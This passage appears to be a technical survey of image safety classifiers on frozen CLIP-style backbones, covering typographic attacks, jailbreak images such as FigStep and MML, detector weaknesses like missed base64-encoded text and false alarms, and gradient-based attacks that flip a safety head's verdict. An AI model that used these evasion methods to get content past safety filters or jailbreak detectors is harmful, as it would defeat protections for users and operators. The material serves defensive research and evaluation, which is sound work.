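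How an operator words the rules also affects performance. In the UnsafeBench experiments, GPT-4V's F1 was 0.61 when the prompt simply asked it to classify the picture as safe or unsafe, and 0.71 when the prompt included the category definitions and told the model to ignore its own.

A small safety head can't receive such instructions. Its weights encode the policy that the labellers followed, so it gives a picture the same score even when the operator's policy changes. If the new policy is only stricter or looser, say by blocking partial nudity as well as full nudity, the operator can adjust the threshold. But a new threshold can't change which pictures score higher than others, and some policies require that. Piao and colleagues, for example, include rules that prohibit ordinary affection but allow sexually suggestive content. A head trained on conventional labels will normally score a suggestive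 picture above an embrace, so any threshold that blocks the embrace also blocks the suggestive picture. The operator then has to relabel examples and train another head. If the embedding doesn't separate the pictures that the policy distinguishes, such as a museum display and an armed threat, the operator also needs a new backbone.

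## Can writing inside a picture change the verdict?

Adding a few words to a photograph can also make it unlike the head's training data, and doing so requires no access to the model. In a typographic attack, the model responds to the added words instead of the depicted object. The tests below measured this effect on everyday objects, skin lesions and a simulated robot, not on image safety classifiers. Any effect on a safety head is therefore an inference, and it would depend on how the head's weights line up with the change the words cause in the embedding.

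### Why CLIP confuses words with things

The weakness became known soon after OpenAI released CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) described units in the model that respond to a concept in several forms. One responded both to pictures of piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", and forcing it to fire made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. CLIP also classified a Granny Smith apple as an iPod when a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" was stuck to it.

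These classifications were zero-shot, so they used no trained head. CLIP embeds the picture and a set of captions, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", and picks the caption most similar to the picture. Others soon noticed that better captions made the mistake much less common. So the picture's embedding still contained information about the apple, and the error came partly from the choice of captions.

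CLIP learned to read text in images because it was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The caption of a bakery photograph may well repeat the word on the shop sign, so a model that reads the sign will match more pairs correctly. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) cites a finding that half the images in LAION-2B, a training set for open versions of CLIP, contain text. When the sign matches the shop, training does not push the model to separate the two, and both end up shifting the embedding in much the same direction.

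A comparison with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, supports this account. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) added words from a set of five to unrelated pictures. The shared words made the pictures' CLIP embeddings so similar that a measure of visual similarity stopped working, but the same measure still worked with DINOv2's embeddings. A safety head on DINOv2 might therefore be less sensitive to what a word means, though the experiment didn't test attacks on such a head.

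### How often the words win

The largest test with real photographs is SCAM, a benchmark of handwritten attacks. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) reports that SCAM covered 99 vision-language models, which lost an average of 26 percentage points of accuracy. In SCAM, text added by computer had effects close to those of handwriting, which matters here because several of the experiments below use text added that way.

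Wang, Zhao and Larson printed each of 579 one-word labels on 30,940 photographs that an open CLIP model had classified correctly. Some words caused far more errors than others. The most effective words had embeddings that were already similar to the photograph's, and photographs that the model had classified with high confidence were harder to attack. Choosing words by similarity raised the success rate by 21% over random choice, even though the attacker could use each word only once. Sometimes the model switched to a label that was neither the object nor the written word, so counting only switches to the written word underestimates the errors.

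For a safety head, this suggests that the pictures most at risk are those already close to something harmless.

### The attention heads that carry text

CLIP's vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and adds one extra position, the class token. The final state of the class token becomes the embedding. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. These heads are part of the backbone and are unrelated to the safety head. Each attention head gives every position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes a weighted mix of their contents to the class token.

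Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the layers where text enters the class token. They printed a wrong label on each picture in a dataset with 100 object classes, then trained two linear classifiers at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the printed word. Object accuracy rose gradually through the model, while word accuracy stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half and passed 99% at the last layer in every model tested.

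To find the attention heads responsible, the team added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally had almost none, and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text. The bottom two rows of the 14-by-14 grid hold 28 of the 196 patches, so a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.14. Most heads scored close to that, but a few scored far above the average. All of these were in the second half of the model, and the word classifier's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers that contained them.

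To test whether the heads that attend to text cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues set the share of the class token's attention that goes to itself in those heads to a value α, leaving 1 − α for the patches. At α = 1, these heads pass nothing from the patches to the class token. Raising α made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. In one illustration, the unaltered model gave a picture of a firearm a 96.8% probability of being a banana and a 3.2% probability of being a firearm. With the text-reading heads suppressed, the probability of "firearm" rose to 75.4%.

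The benefit of suppressing heads depends on choosing the right ones. As a control, Liu, Ye and colleagues later suppressed random sets of late-layer heads in five CLIP models, with 20 draws per model. The average gain under attack was never above 7.9 points and was negative for three models, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points.

Replacing the words with scrambled characters produced almost the same ranking of attention heads in a small CLIP model (a rank correlation of 0.98) and a similar one in a larger model (0.79). The heads respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable.

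### Turning the reading off

Dyslexify makes the suppression permanent without retraining the backbone. It ranks the attention heads by how much they attend to text, then tries removing each one's contribution to the class token. It keeps a removal if accuracy on attacked pictures improves, and stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point. It selected 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 29 of 288 in ViT-L.

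Two methods from 2026 choose the heads differently. The training-free one, from *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), draws random directions in each attention head's output. It then scores each patch by how much the output in a given direction would grow if the head attended slightly more to that patch. The score is A(V − F), where A is the patch's current attention weight, V is its value in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average over all positions. For example, a patch with A = 0.2, V = 0.9 and F = 0.5 scores 0.08. If V were also 0.5, the patch would score zero however much attention it received, because its value would equal the average. The method selects heads in which text patches score unusually high. It needs 1,280 pictures and takes less than a minute per model on one processor.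 Dyslexify took about six and a half hours on ViT-L with its full training set, though Hufe and colleagues say that a much smaller sample gives nearly the same result.

The same group's other method trains a dictionary of features for each attention head, so it isn't strictly training-free, though it needs no labels. For each feature, it collects the pictures that activate the feature most. The feature probably represents an object if those pictures show similar objects, or text if they have only writing in common. An optional trigger then suppresses a selected head only when the head's output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures.

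The table shows average accuracy across five CLIP models that outside groups trained on LAION-2B. RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 attacked pictures. The last column uses photographs to which an image editor added signs, billboards, watermarks and other writing.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Inserted writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
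| Dyslexify, as re-run by the 2026 group | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Dictionary, always on | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Dictionary, with trigger | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

Hufe and colleagues measured an average of 68.5% for Dyslexify on RTA-100 in their own tests, so part of its deficit depends on who ran the test. The dictionary method's largest gain was 46.9 points, for one model on a small set of sticky-note photographs. With that method, the largest model lost 3.3 points on ordinary pictures, far more than the average, but the trigger cut that loss to 0.4 points.

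Defense-Prefix, an older method, learns a token that is placed before each class name in the caption. It can't help an ordinary safety head, which doesn't use captions. The other methods change the embedding, so they could help, but an operator would have to recheck the head and probably reset its threshold or retrain it. All the accuracies in the table come from zero-shot classification, not from a head trained on the old embeddings.

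A simpler defence, blurring the text, did better than Dyslexify on attacked pictures for all five models. Hufe and colleagues ran a text detector on each picture and blurred every region it found. On ViT-L, this raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 51.9% to 75.1%, compared with 72.2% for Dyslexify. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by no more than 0.3 points. Blurring requires an extra detector run for every picture, and it also removes whatever the text box covers.

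None of these defences removes the problem. With the random-direction method, ViT-L/14 still chose the written word for 21.2% of the RTA-100 pictures, down from 39.0%. The results also don't cover an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker can try different words, and the experiments with 579 words show that the choice matters a great deal. Hufe and colleagues considered an adaptive attack infeasible because writing can't be optimised through gradients, but trying words doesn't require gradients. The dictionary paper is more cautious and lists extreme warping, very low contrast and handwriting as possible ways around the defence, although its sticky-note photographs already test handwriting to some extent.

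The benefit also shrinks when a system uses more than the class token. Vision-language models usually pass all the patches to the language model, so text in the image can still reach it. When Liu and colleagues turned off text-reading heads in the vision encoders of seven such models, average accuracy under attack rose by less than two points in each, and barely at all in the InternVL models. A safety head trained on patch features, or on the internal features of a chat model, may gain just as little from these methods.

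### What added words do to a safety score

Adding words to a picture can change a linear head's score only if the words move the embedding in a direction that the head gives weight to. Whether the score rises or falls depends on the weights, so added words can get an unsafe picture past the classifier or cause a safe one to be blocked.

The toy head from earlier shows both. Its picture had the embedding (0.80, 0.60) and a score of 1.6. We can add a third number to the embedding that represents whatever the written word names and is zero in the original picture. If the word raises this number to 1 and the system then scales the embedding back to length 1, the embedding becomes about (0.57, 0.42, 0.71).

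| Picture | Head's weight on the third number | Score before | Score after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0 | 1.6 | 0.84 | still flagged |
| Unsafe | −2 | 1.6 | −0.58 | now passes |
| Safe, (0.28, 0.96) | +2 | −0.84 | 0.53 | now flagged |

In the top row, the word only dilutes the original content, and the score falls but stays positive. A safety head compares one score with a fixed threshold, so strong evidence of harm can survive the addition of an unrelated word. A zero-shot object classifier instead chooses the best match, so it can switch to the word even if the evidence for the object is as strong as before. Attack success rates on object classifiers may therefore overstate how often writing would get an unsafe picture through.

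The middle row requires a negative weight, and ordinary training can produce one. Suppose the third number is high in photographs of geese, and the training set contains many of them, all labelled safe. Training then gives that number a negative weight, so a high value lowers the score. Because CLIP maps the written word "goose" close to the bird, writing the word in a picture lowers the score too.

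The head receives no correction for this error if no training picture combines an unsafe scene with a harmless word. With the usual loss function, each training picture changes the weights in proportion to (σ(s) − y)φ(x), where y is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, so every change lies along the embedding of a picture in the training set. The head might even learn to use writing as a cue, for example if most of the pornographic pictures carry a website's watermark and few of the safe ones do.

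Training on pictures where the words and the scene disagree could help, because the embedding still holds some information about the object. Hufe and colleagues trained linear heads on such pictures to recognise the object, and the heads improved steadily through the layers. But the objects were ordinary ones, which are usually large and clear. A small wound or an insulting gesture may leave a weaker trace in the embedding when the picture also contains a prominent word.

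### The nearest evidence to a safety verdict

Hufe and colleagues' test on skin lesions is the closest to a safety classifier because it has only two classes, benign and malignant. They wrote the wrong diagnosis on each picture and tested WhyLesionCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Accuracy on one large collection fell from 77.8% to 55.2%, and the Dyslexify defense raised it to 70.9%. On a melanoma set, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 62.1% and recovered to 81.4%. If the model had always followed the writing, its accuracy would have been zero, so the writing did not change the verdict on many pictures.

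The test was zero-shot, but a zero-shot classifier with two classes is equivalent to a linear head. The model labels a picture "malignant" if its embedding φ(x) is more similar to the malignant caption's embedding, t₁, than to the benign caption's, t₂. This is the same as (t₁ − t₂)·φ(x) > 0, which is a linear head with weights w = t₁ − t₂ and constant b = 0. The result therefore shows that writing inside a picture can flip many verdicts of a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings.

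It is also close to a worst case. The classifier's weights came from the captions for the two diagnoses, and the attack wrote those same diagnoses on the pictures, so it moved their embeddings almost exactly along w. A safety head's weights usually come from labelled photographs, and a single word is unlikely to match them as well. Filters that compare a picture with text embeddings, such as Q16 and Stable Diffusion's filter, are more like the lesion classifier and probably more vulnerable to this attack.

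Iranmanesh and Liu found that writing alone could push a similarity score over a fixed threshold. In their simulation, a household robot had to find an object, pick it up and deliver it. A separate detector located objects, but a frozen CLIP encoder could override its label if a cropped image's similarity to the target's name passed the threshold. The attacker placed stickers with that name around the house. In 59 runs where the researchers could attribute a failure to the stickers rather than to the robot's other weaknesses, the attack succeeded 67.8% of the time, and the robot often carried off the wrong object.

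The sticker raised the score for the thing it named, which is equivalent to a false alarm. A safety filter could fail in the same way on a suicide-prevention poster or a news graphic about guns. An unsafe picture gets through only if its score falls far enough, which the robot experiment didn't test. The lesion results make this plausible, but they don't show how often it would happen with image safety heads.

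### When the words are the harm

Suppressing text creates a different problem for moderation, because sometimes the writing is what makes a picture unsafe. A hateful meme can consist of an ordinary photograph and a slur. If the backbone no longer passes the slur to the embedding, a head trained on that embedding can't detect it. The same applies to a harmful request written in an image for a chat model to read.

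Hufe and colleagues measured the loss in reading ability with a word-recognition test, in which CLIP had to pick the written word from a list. Dyslexify reduced accuracy by 8 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the length of the list. For ViT-L with the shorter list, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.5%. Hufe and colleagues conclude that the modified models are unsuitable wherever reading text is useful, which includes much of content moderation. The dictionary paper leaves this problem to future work. Its trigger is unlikely to help, because it switches the suppression on for pictures with prominent text, including memes.

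An operator could keep both abilities by running two checks. One would classify the picture with the text suppressed or blurred, and the other would extract the text and pass it to a text filter. The system would block the picture if either check flagged it. Two checks that each wrongly flag 5% of safe pictures would together wrongly flag 5% to 10%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

This arrangement would catch a slur on a harmless photograph and an unsafe photograph with a harmless word on it. It would still miss memes whose picture and caption are each harmless but hateful in combination. Detecting those requires a classifier that processes the picture and caption together, so it needs the text that the suppression methods remove.

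## Does the head recognise unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak image?

People make jailbreak images to get a vision-language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The harm lies in the model's answer, so the image itself can look harmless. A safety head trained to block pornography and gore may pass such an image and still be correct according to its training labels. An operator who relies on the head to protect the model still has to count that as a bypass.

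The tests described here cover guard models and classifiers that use a vision-language model's internal features. Conclusions drawn from them about a small head that receives only the image are partly inference.

### What the image gives away

The simplest kind of jailbreak image is a picture of text. In the FigStep benchmark, the attacker puts a request the model would otherwise refuse into the picture and adds a written instruction that sounds harmless. Another benchmark, MML, also disguises the writing, for example by mirroring, rotating or encoding it, and FC-Attack presents the request as a flowchart. CLIP embeddings contain a lot of information about printed words. A head could therefore probably learn to recognise some harmful writing if its training set included examples, but a head trained only on photographs has not been trained to do this.

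A picture can also supply the harmful part of a request that sounds harmless in writing. For example, someone might upload a photograph of a weapon and ask how to use "this". An image head could flag the photograph because the weapon is visible. VLSBench contains cases like this, with unsafe pictures and safe requests. In the SIUO benchmark, however, the picture and the request are each safe, and only the combination is unsafe. For example, a photograph of two household cleaners might come with a question about mixing them, and the photograph alone would contain nothing for a head to flag.

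Other attackers optimise the pixels of an ordinary picture to make the model more likely to answer harmful requests. In an attack called VAJM, one altered picture works with several harmful requests, and UMK also optimises the accompanying text. Because the picture may show nothing harmful, the head could detect the attack only from traces of the alteration, and training on depicted harm doesn't train it to detect those traces.

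*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits this account well. It tested the guard model LlavaGuard on several sets of jailbreak images. LlavaGuard caught 42.1% of the VLSBench items, where the danger is usually shown in the picture, but only 3.4% of the FigStep items, where it is written as text.

### One picture, many requests

An image-only head gives a picture the same score whatever request accompanies it. If 100 people upload the photograph of household cleaners, the head has to flag all 100 uploads or none, even if 97 people ask which cleaner is better for tiles and three ask how to hurt somebody with one.

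If the safe and unsafe halves of a test set use the same pictures, any head will give both halves the same scores, so its AUROC will be 0.5. More training data can't fix this, because the head's input doesn't contain the information that separates the two halves.

Giving the classifier the request removes this limit but doesn't make the task easy. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 183,977 test items from 37 sources, covering text, pictures, audio and video. More than half are jailbreaks, of 22 types. The main comparison covers 15 models, some dedicated guards and others general models prompted to act as guards. All could read the request as well as the picture, yet their average recall was 0.63 on VLSBench and 0.39 on SIUO.

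### Which parts of a jailbreak matter most

Most jailbreak benchmarks change several things at once, so it's unclear whether a high success rate is due to the wording, the picture or the way the request was delivered. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied these separately. It combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing them in words, five kinds of relevant picture and two ways of delivering them, as typed text or as text rendered in an image. That gave 16,320 items for each of 16 vision-language models, and GPT-5 judged whether each answer gave real help with the harmful goal. The experiment didn't test whether a detector would notice the attacks.

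Framing affected success rates more than any other factor in the experiment. With the harmful goal held constant, success rates for the most and least effective framings differed by more than 40 percentage points. When the attacker types the request, the framing isn't in the image, so an image-only head can't respond to it.

The choice of picture had a smaller effect, which a separate comparison with irrelevant pictures helps to isolate.

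| Picture sent with the request | Share of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Nature scene | 35.5% |
| Random noise | 35.5% |
| Blank | 37.0% |
| Dangerous context | 43.2% |
| Professional role | 43.6% |
| Task scenario | 44.9% |
| Identity credential | 45.2% |
| Authorisation document | 47.7% |

Adding a picture made little difference to compliance unless its content was relevant. Among the relevant pictures, an authorisation document raised compliance most and a dangerous scene least. The gap between them was only 4.5 points, so the exact order matters less than the fact that innocent-looking documents worked at least as well as dangerous scenes. This is a problem for an image filter, which is most likely to flag a dangerous scene and has no reason to flag a letter or an identity card.

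Rendering requests in images didn't make them more effective on average, as models gave harmful answers to 40.6% of the rendered requests and 50.7% of the typed ones. Misreading explains little of the difference, because the figures were 42.3% and 50.9% after Wang and colleagues excluded answers in which the model had misunderstood its input. The difference between the two formats ranged from less than one point for some models to 50.5 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Even if the head caught every harmful picture of text, an attacker could still type the request, so the system would also need a text filter.

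### Classifiers that read the model's internal features

A vision-language model processes the picture and the request together, so a head trained on its internal features can use both. OMNIGUARD, which Verma and colleagues released in May 2025, is a classifier of this kind. For images, it uses the open model Molmo-7B as a frozen backbone.

Verma and colleagues first looked for the layer where a picture and its caption have the most similar representations. They took 517 examples from MM-Vet v2, a general test of vision-language models, and had Molmo-7B write the captions. For each layer they calculated

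U = (average similarity of matching pairs) − (average similarity of mismatched pairs)

If matching pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.7 and mismatched pairs 0.4, U would be 0.3. Subtracting the mismatched average prevents a layer that represents all inputs alike from scoring highly. U was highest at layer 22 of 28. The team averaged that layer's features over all positions in the input and trained a network with two hidden layers on the result. They hope that a network that learns to recognise harm in one form of input will also recognise it in another.

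On six collections of jailbreak images with requests, OMNIGUARD caught an average of 95.4%, including 100% of FigStep, 99.8% of MM-SafetyBench and 92.2% of VLSBench. VLMGuard, another method that Verma and colleagues trained on the same data, caught 88.7%. OMNIGUARD also caught nearly all the MML pictures with mirrored or rotated writing, but only 0.4% of those with writing in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The team warns that OMNIGUARD may fail whenever the underlying model doesn't understand the input, and the base64 failure looks like such a case.

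*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for unfamiliar attacks that uses no jailbreaks in training. A linear classifier is trained on each layer of the protected model to estimate the probability that an input is unsafe, using the features at the input's last position. The detector keeps the classifiers that reach 90% accuracy on validation data and collects their probabilities in a list, S.

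An autoencoder then compresses the list S and reconstructs it as Ŝ. Because it was trained only on lists from safe inputs, it should reconstruct familiar patterns well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the list and its reconstruction, δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖². If three layers give an input unsafe probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the autoencoder returns 0.1 for each, then δ = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.34, and a system with a threshold of 0.25 flags the input.

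The layer classifiers train on only 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, with another 100 pairs for validation, and the autoencoder trains on only 320 safe inputs, with 80 for validation. The unsafe requests come from AdvBench, a list of openly harmful instructions, and the safe ones come from GQA, a collection of questions about pictures. An image generator made a matching picture for each request.

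Liang and colleagues used six attacks: FC-Attack, MML, VAJM, UMK, JOOD and HADES. JOOD transforms inputs into unfamiliar forms, and HADES combines constructed pictures with optimised changes. They took the safe inputs from MM-Vet v2 and compared Learning to Detect with five detectors that need no training on attacks. MirrorCheck, CIDER and JailGuard use the protected model's inputs and outputs, while GradSafe and HiddenDetect use its gradients or internal features. The table gives averages over the six attacks, except in the last column.

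| Protected model | AUROC | Best rival's AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall on MML at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.98 | 0.82 (HiddenDetect) | 48.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.98 | 0.94 (GradSafe) | 76.4% | 0% |
| CogVLM | 0.97 | 0.83 (HiddenDetect) | 71.7% | 0% |

The competing methods were much less consistent across attacks. On LLaVA, GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.99 for MML but 0.03 for UMK, so it ranked nearly every UMK attack as safer than the safe questions.

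Learning to Detect's own result on MML also combines a high AUROC with poor recall. On LLaVA, AUROC was 0.96, but the detector caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The distribution of scores in an earlier version of the work, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), explains why. Every MML attack on LLaVA scored between 0.44 and 0.54. Most safe questions scored far lower, but the highest reached 0.75. If a few per cent of safe questions score above 0.54, an operator who accepts only 1% false positives has to set the threshold above all the MML scores, and every MML attack gets through. At a threshold chosen to flag about 10% of safe inputs, the detector catches nearly all the attacks. The test included at most 400 safe questions, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to four questions at most, and a few unusual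 ones can change the result considerably.

### Could the detectors be separating datasets?

Both detectors learned from safe examples in some datasets and unsafe examples in others. A classifier can then score well by recognising which dataset an example came from, as the 2026 probe study found with several public benchmarks.

The risk is greater for OMNIGUARD. Its image classifier was trained on 3,024 harmful items from JailBreakV-28K and VLSafe, and 517 harmless ones, all from MM-Vet v2. It could therefore separate the classes by any consistent difference in wording or picture style between the harmful and harmless sources. The reported results wouldn't reveal this, because the paper gives only the share of harmful queries caught and no false-positive rate for images.

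Some of the tests were also not entirely unfamiliar. JailBreakV-28K includes FigStep attacks and pictures generated to match a harmful query. Many of MM-SafetyBench's images are generated in the same way as those pictures. A random sample of 2,000 items from JailBreakV-28K probably contained both kinds, so OMNIGUARD's near-perfect scores on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are weak evidence of how it handles new families.

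Learning to Detect controls for picture style better, because the same generator made the pictures for both classes. But GQA's requests are questions about visible objects and AdvBench's are harmful instructions, so the layer classifiers could partly be separating questions from commands. The classifiers' accuracy passed 90% by the fourth layer. Liang and colleagues suggest that visual information helps the model represent safety early, but a difference in phrasing would also show up early. When they replaced AdvBench with HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, average AUROC changed by less than 0.02. The safe examples still came from GQA, though, so this doesn't rule out that the classifiers rely partly on phrasing.

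Changing the safe test questions had a much larger effect. When Liang and colleagues took the questions from SEED-Bench, another general test of vision-language models, AUROC was 0.9999 for all three models, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate was at least 99.8% for every attack. With questions from MM-Vet v2, average AUROC fell to between 0.97 and 0.98. In the later version, recall on MML at the same false-positive rate was zero for all three models with MM-Vet v2 questions, compared with 100% in the SEED-Bench test.

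One safe MM-Vet v2 item, a request for code that reproduces a figure, scored higher than an MML attack. The detector's scores seem to depend partly on how unusual a task is. That can't be the whole explanation, because harmless university-level questions on art, computer science and mathematics had average scores close to those of MM-Vet v2 and well below those of the attacks, so the internal features probably contain some information about harm. The SEED-Bench result doesn't establish how well the detector would work on an operator's own traffic.

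### Recognising harm or recognising a format

A stronger test would present harmless content in the format of a jailbreak. Omni-UBench does this by taking harmless pictures from MME, a general benchmark, and replacing their questions with stock instructions from jailbreak datasets. The combinations are harmless, so every flag is a false positive. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the pictures in VLSBench and MM-SafetyBench with blank ones.

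The benchmark includes a version of OMNIGUARD, called MultiGuard, that its team rebuilt on a different backbone, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The column labelled OmniGuard-7B covers a different system that another team later released under the same name. That system is a complete guard model trained to write out its reasoning.

| Test | Average of 15 models | MultiGuard | OmniGuard-7B (later system) | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
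|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep, recall | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| MML, recall | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| VLSBench, recall | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| SIUO, recall | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Harmless picture, jailbreak-like wording, false positives | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Blank pictures, false positives | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

MultiGuard caught every FigStep and MML item, but this is weak evidence that it recognises unfamiliar jailbreak images, because it also flagged 84% of harmless MME pictures paired with jailbreak-like wording. It passed essentially all the MME pictures with their original questions, so the wording caused the false alarms. MultiGuard also flagged 79% of VLSBench and MM-SafetyBench items with the pictures blanked, only slightly less than the 83% or so it flagged with the pictures in place (calculated from each benchmark's size and MultiGuard's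 recall on it).

These results don't transfer exactly to the original OMNIGUARD, which used a different backbone and may have had different training data. But they show that this type of classifier can get perfect recall on jailbreak images even when its decisions depend little on what the images contain.

Training a full guard on jailbreaks can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on a mixture in which all the jailbreak examples were unsafe and the harmless pictures came from ordinary question sets. The model's recall rose from 0.75 to 1.00 on FigStep and from 0.13 to 1.00 on MML, which wasn't in the training mixture. But its false positive rate on harmless pictures with jailbreak-like wording also rose, from 45% to 88%, so the MML result isn't clear evidence that the guard recognises unfamiliar attacks.

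The trade-off is more severe for some models than for others. The same kind of training raised MiniCPM-o 4.5's recall on MML from 0 to 0.94, while its false positives on that test rose only from 4% to 19%. The later OmniGuard almost never raised a false alarm but missed most of the MML and SIUO items. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught most of both but also flagged more than a third of the harmless pictures with suspicious wording.

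An image-only head can't make this mistake because it never receives the typed instruction. It could make the visual equivalent if its training set contained harmful pictures of text but no harmless ones in the same layout. Adding harmless requests in the same fonts, flowcharts and disguises would force the head to use the content, if the embedding represents it.

### Attacks aimed at the detector

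Learning to Detect depends on jailbreaks leaving traces inside the model. When Liang and colleagues plotted the layer classifiers' outputs, the average attack fell between the safe and the openly unsafe inputs. They explain that the attacks were designed to change the model's final answer, so the intermediate layers still showed traces of the harmful request. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to remove those traces too, and the paper acknowledges that its evaluation doesn't cover adaptive attacks that manipulate the internal features.

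Even ordinary pictures can change those features in a way that may affect a detector. Wang and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B the same harmful requests with either an authorisation document or a picture of a dangerous scene. The model's internal features differed more between the two conditions in later layers, and the shift had the same direction across all nine categories of harm. At the layer where the features differed most, the model also paid less attention to the words describing the harm when the request came with the document. The experiment didn't include a detector, so it doesn't show whether one trained on such features would learn to recognise the shift or lose part of the signal it relies on.

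## Why does the head inherit the backbone's weaknesses?

The head receives only a picture's embedding, so an attacker who alters the picture can change the head's classification only by moving that embedding. How far the embedding can move depends on the backbone, so a head trained on a frozen backbone inherits its weaknesses. For a linear head, a short calculation gives how far the embedding must move to change the classification. The experiments described below tested classifiers of everyday objects, traffic signs and deepfakes, so applying their results to image safety heads is an inference.

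### How far the embedding has to move

The earlier limit on how far two pictures' scores can differ also applies to a picture and its altered copy. If δ is the change to the pixels and ‖·‖ stands for ordinary length, the constant b cancels out and the limit becomes:

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| = |w·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x))| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

The score reaches this limit only when the embedding moves exactly along w.

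Suppose all embeddings have length 1, ‖w‖ is 10, and an unsafe picture scores 3, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the picture passes once its score falls to 0, so its embedding has to move by at least 3/10 = 0.3, an angle of about 17 degrees. On average, JPEG-compressed copies of a picture stay within 0.168 of each other in CLIP ViT-L/14's embedding space, and a shift of that size would leave this picture flagged.

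The attacker may need to move the embedding by more than 0.3, because an embedding of fixed length can't always move straight towards the boundary. If this embedding pointed exactly along w, it would have to turn about 46 degrees to lower the score by 3.

A high probability does not by itself make a classification harder to change. Doubling w and b raises the score to 6 and the probability to 0.998, but it also doubles ‖w‖, so the required movement is still 0.3. Robustness depends on the distance from the embedding to the boundary, which is the score divided by ‖w‖.

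Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes it easier to get flagged pictures past the classifier. With a threshold of 0.95, the score has to fall only from 3 to 2.94, and a movement of 0.006 could be enough.

### The attacker's search

A white-box attacker wants the lowest score that the pixel budget ε allows. As an optimisation problem, this is:

minimise s(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and every pixel remaining a valid colour

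Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for a solution. It calculates the gradient, which measures how much the score would change with a small change in each colour value, and shifts the values in the direction that lowers the score. It then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value, a step called projection, and repeats both steps on the new image.

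The gradient has two ingredients:

∇s(x) = J(x)ᵀw

Here J(x) is a table of how each number in the embedding changes with each colour value. The head contributes only w, while J(x) comes entirely from the backbone, so anyone who has downloaded the backbone can calculate J(x).

Many changes too small to notice can together change the score substantially. Suppose that moving any one of the 150,528 colour values across its full range would change the score by only 0.001. If each value can move by at most 8/255 of that range, it can change the score by about 0.00003. When all the changes push the score down, they lower it by about 4.7, enough to cancel a score of 3. When their directions are random, most of them cancel out and the score typically changes by about 0.01. Real networks behave this simply only for small changes, but the example helps explain why random noise changed almost no verdicts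 in the UnsafeBench attack test while PGD changed nearly all of them.

PGD can get stuck because a deep network's score is an irregular function of the pixels. A perturbation that changes the verdict shows a real weakness, but if PGD finds none, a better search might still succeed.

### Two theorems about linear heads

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) turns the inequality into two theorems. Both use the farthest distance a picture's embedding can move under any permitted change to the picture. The average of this distance over a set of pictures is the backbone's adversarial sensitivity score, A. Calculating A requires no labels or head, so a developer can estimate it before training a classifier.

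The first theorem limits how much an attack can raise the classifier's average loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

loss under attack − ordinary loss ≤ L(W) × C₁ × A + C₂ × √(ln(2/ρ)/(2n))

L(W) measures the size of the head's weights, C₁ is the steepest rate at which the loss can change with the head's output, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. The last term accounts for sampling error from using n pictures, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − ρ. For 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence, the sampling term is about 0.014 × C₂. For a safety head with one score and the usual logistic loss, L(W) is ‖w‖ and C₁ is 1, so an attack can raise the average loss by at most ‖w‖ × A, apart from sampling error.

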